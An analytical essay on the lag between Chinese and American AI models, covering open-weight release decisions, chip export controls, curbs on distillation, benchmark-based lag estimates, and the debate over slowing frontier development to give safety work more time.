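Developers that publish open weights can cut off access only to their future models. Meta argued for open models in 2024, but in July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Meta executives had discussed abandoning the open release of the company's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, though it said it would eventually offer open versions.

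Alibaba took over most of Meta's role, but it began doing so before Meta retreated. Qwen was already the most popular base for new derivatives in early 2025, so developers seem to have left Llama mainly because they preferred other models. Losing those developers may have given Meta less reason to publish. Open models' average lag had risen only slightly by May 2026, which suggests that Meta's absence did little harm while Chinese developers were publishing so much.

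Baidu had been committed to closed models until a new source appeared. Less than four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its ERNIE 4.5 models, and it cited DeepSeek as a reason. DeepSeek therefore increased the supply of open weights beyond its own releases, a kind of influence that lineage networks and citation counts don't record. Baidu might eventually have changed its policy anyway, because it is hard to charge for a closed model when a rival gives away a better one.

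Alibaba kept its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, closed in November 2026, after showing signs of such a move by April. Users can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger open model. Losing Alibaba's smaller models would probably set users back by several months at most. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the American company Thinking Machines Lab released a model with the same score, Inkling 2 Mini, several months later. Other Chinese developers might have filled the gap sooner, though some of them may have learned from Qwen.

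The chip rule could make Chinese developers more willing to release their models openly. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argued in 2025 that the chip shortage partly explained their open releases. A developer that can't serve all its customers can let other companies host its model. A few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot admitted that the model was extremely slow. Restricting chips may delay the next Kimi model but also give Moonshot more reason to release it openly.

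### Is the Chinese lag growing to nine months?

Tom's Hardware says that curbs on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, but it gives no calculation. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open models were three to six months behind. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind as a general gap in intelligence, although that estimate was only about hacking.

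Nine months would not be unprecedented, since the Chinese lag reached 14 months in 2024.

Recent scores from Artificial Analysis seem to show a sudden collapse.

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Anthropic model | 60 (Fable 5) | 65 (Fable 5.2) |
| Leading Chinese model | 57 (Kimi K3) | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Difference | 3 | 18 |

But Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two dates. Moonshot's newer model, K3.1 Pro, scores ten points lower than K3 did in July, though it is very unlikely to be that much worse. The new version of the index includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model invents facts. To measure any real change, one would have to score K3 and Fable 5 on the new index too. Converting an 18-point difference into months would also require knowing when American models first passed 47.

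The American models improved too. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the chip rule took effect, so the rule cannot explain its score. Epoch AI expects leading companies to increasingly use their best models to speed up their research, which would widen the gap even if Chinese developers kept improving at the same rate.

A longer wait between releases would increase the average lag in a more predictable way. If leaders improve steadily:

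average lag = lag at launch + half the interval between releases

K3 was 4.4 months behind the frontier at launch. If each new Moonshot model launched with the same lag, the company's average lag would be 7.4 months with a release every six months and 10.4 months with one every 12 months. The lag for China as a whole would grow less, because other developers release models in between. An average of nine months is therefore plausible for 2027, but nobody has yet shown that the curbs are increasing the lag.

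The next flagship models may help separate the causes. If the chip rule is responsible, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall back further than DeepSeek. For example, if Moonshot's lag grows by five months and DeepSeek's by two, the extra three months would be a rough estimate of the rule's effect, assuming the two lags would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the main cause is faster progress in America, both lags should grow by similar amounts. The effect of the defences against distillation is harder to isolate, because they affect nearly all the Chinese developers at once.

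### How large a lead is enough?

Anthropic's chief executive makes the strongest case for keeping a large lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must slow AI improvement so that safety work can keep up, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, so democracies should keep that lead as large as possible.

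If the lead is seven months and American companies drop to half speed while Chinese ones carry on as before, the lead lasts 14 months. The Americans make seven months of progress in that time, so slowing down gives them seven extra months for safety work. Slowing by a different amount gives the same gain, because the Chinese companies catch up once the delay equals the lead. Most estimates put the lead at four to eight months, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

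The calculation assumes that followers keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. AI Under Heaven argues that an American slowdown would be fairly safe because Chinese developers mostly copy. This is a problem for anyone who wants both a slowdown and a crackdown on distillation, because the more Chinese developers depend on American outputs, the more a slowdown would hold them back too, while a crackdown would add less to the lead if they depend on those outputs less. Chip controls avoid this problem because a follower needs chips whether or not it copies.

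Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, replied to Amodei in ChinaTalk in December 2026. People in Washington told Qian that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how big it had to be. Qian thinks the fear of China rests largely on advantages that matter little at the frontier. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but can't turn the surplus into computing power without advanced chips. If evidence of a lead never reassures anyone, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. Qian is right that a policy without a target can't succeed, but this doesn't show that the current lead is large enough.

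The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that this advantage matters more than a few months of research, particularly as AI does more of the research. On that view, the United States could slow down without losing its lead as long as its chip advantage lasts.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. It cites a game-theory paper in which the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. In that model, the follower stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt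 to preserve an American monopoly.

Another objection to the curbs is that they encourage China to replace what it has lost. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable over time. Zhang gives a similar reason for ByteDance's ban, which is that a developer that can't copy has to do more original work. AI Under Heaven compares distillation with the Soviet Union's copying of American chips, which the historian Chris Miller blames for keeping the country permanently behind. By that reasoning, cutting off American outputs might eventually help Chinese developers.

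Chinese companies have so far replaced model outputs much more easily than chips. Within months, Moonshot apparently found other models whose outputs it could train on. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, however, performs 2 quadrillion operations a second at low precision, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei can partly compensate by using more chips, but those chips also have to run reliably for months. Triolo calls 2027 critical for finding out whether they can. Chan says the real benchmark will be the performance of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips.
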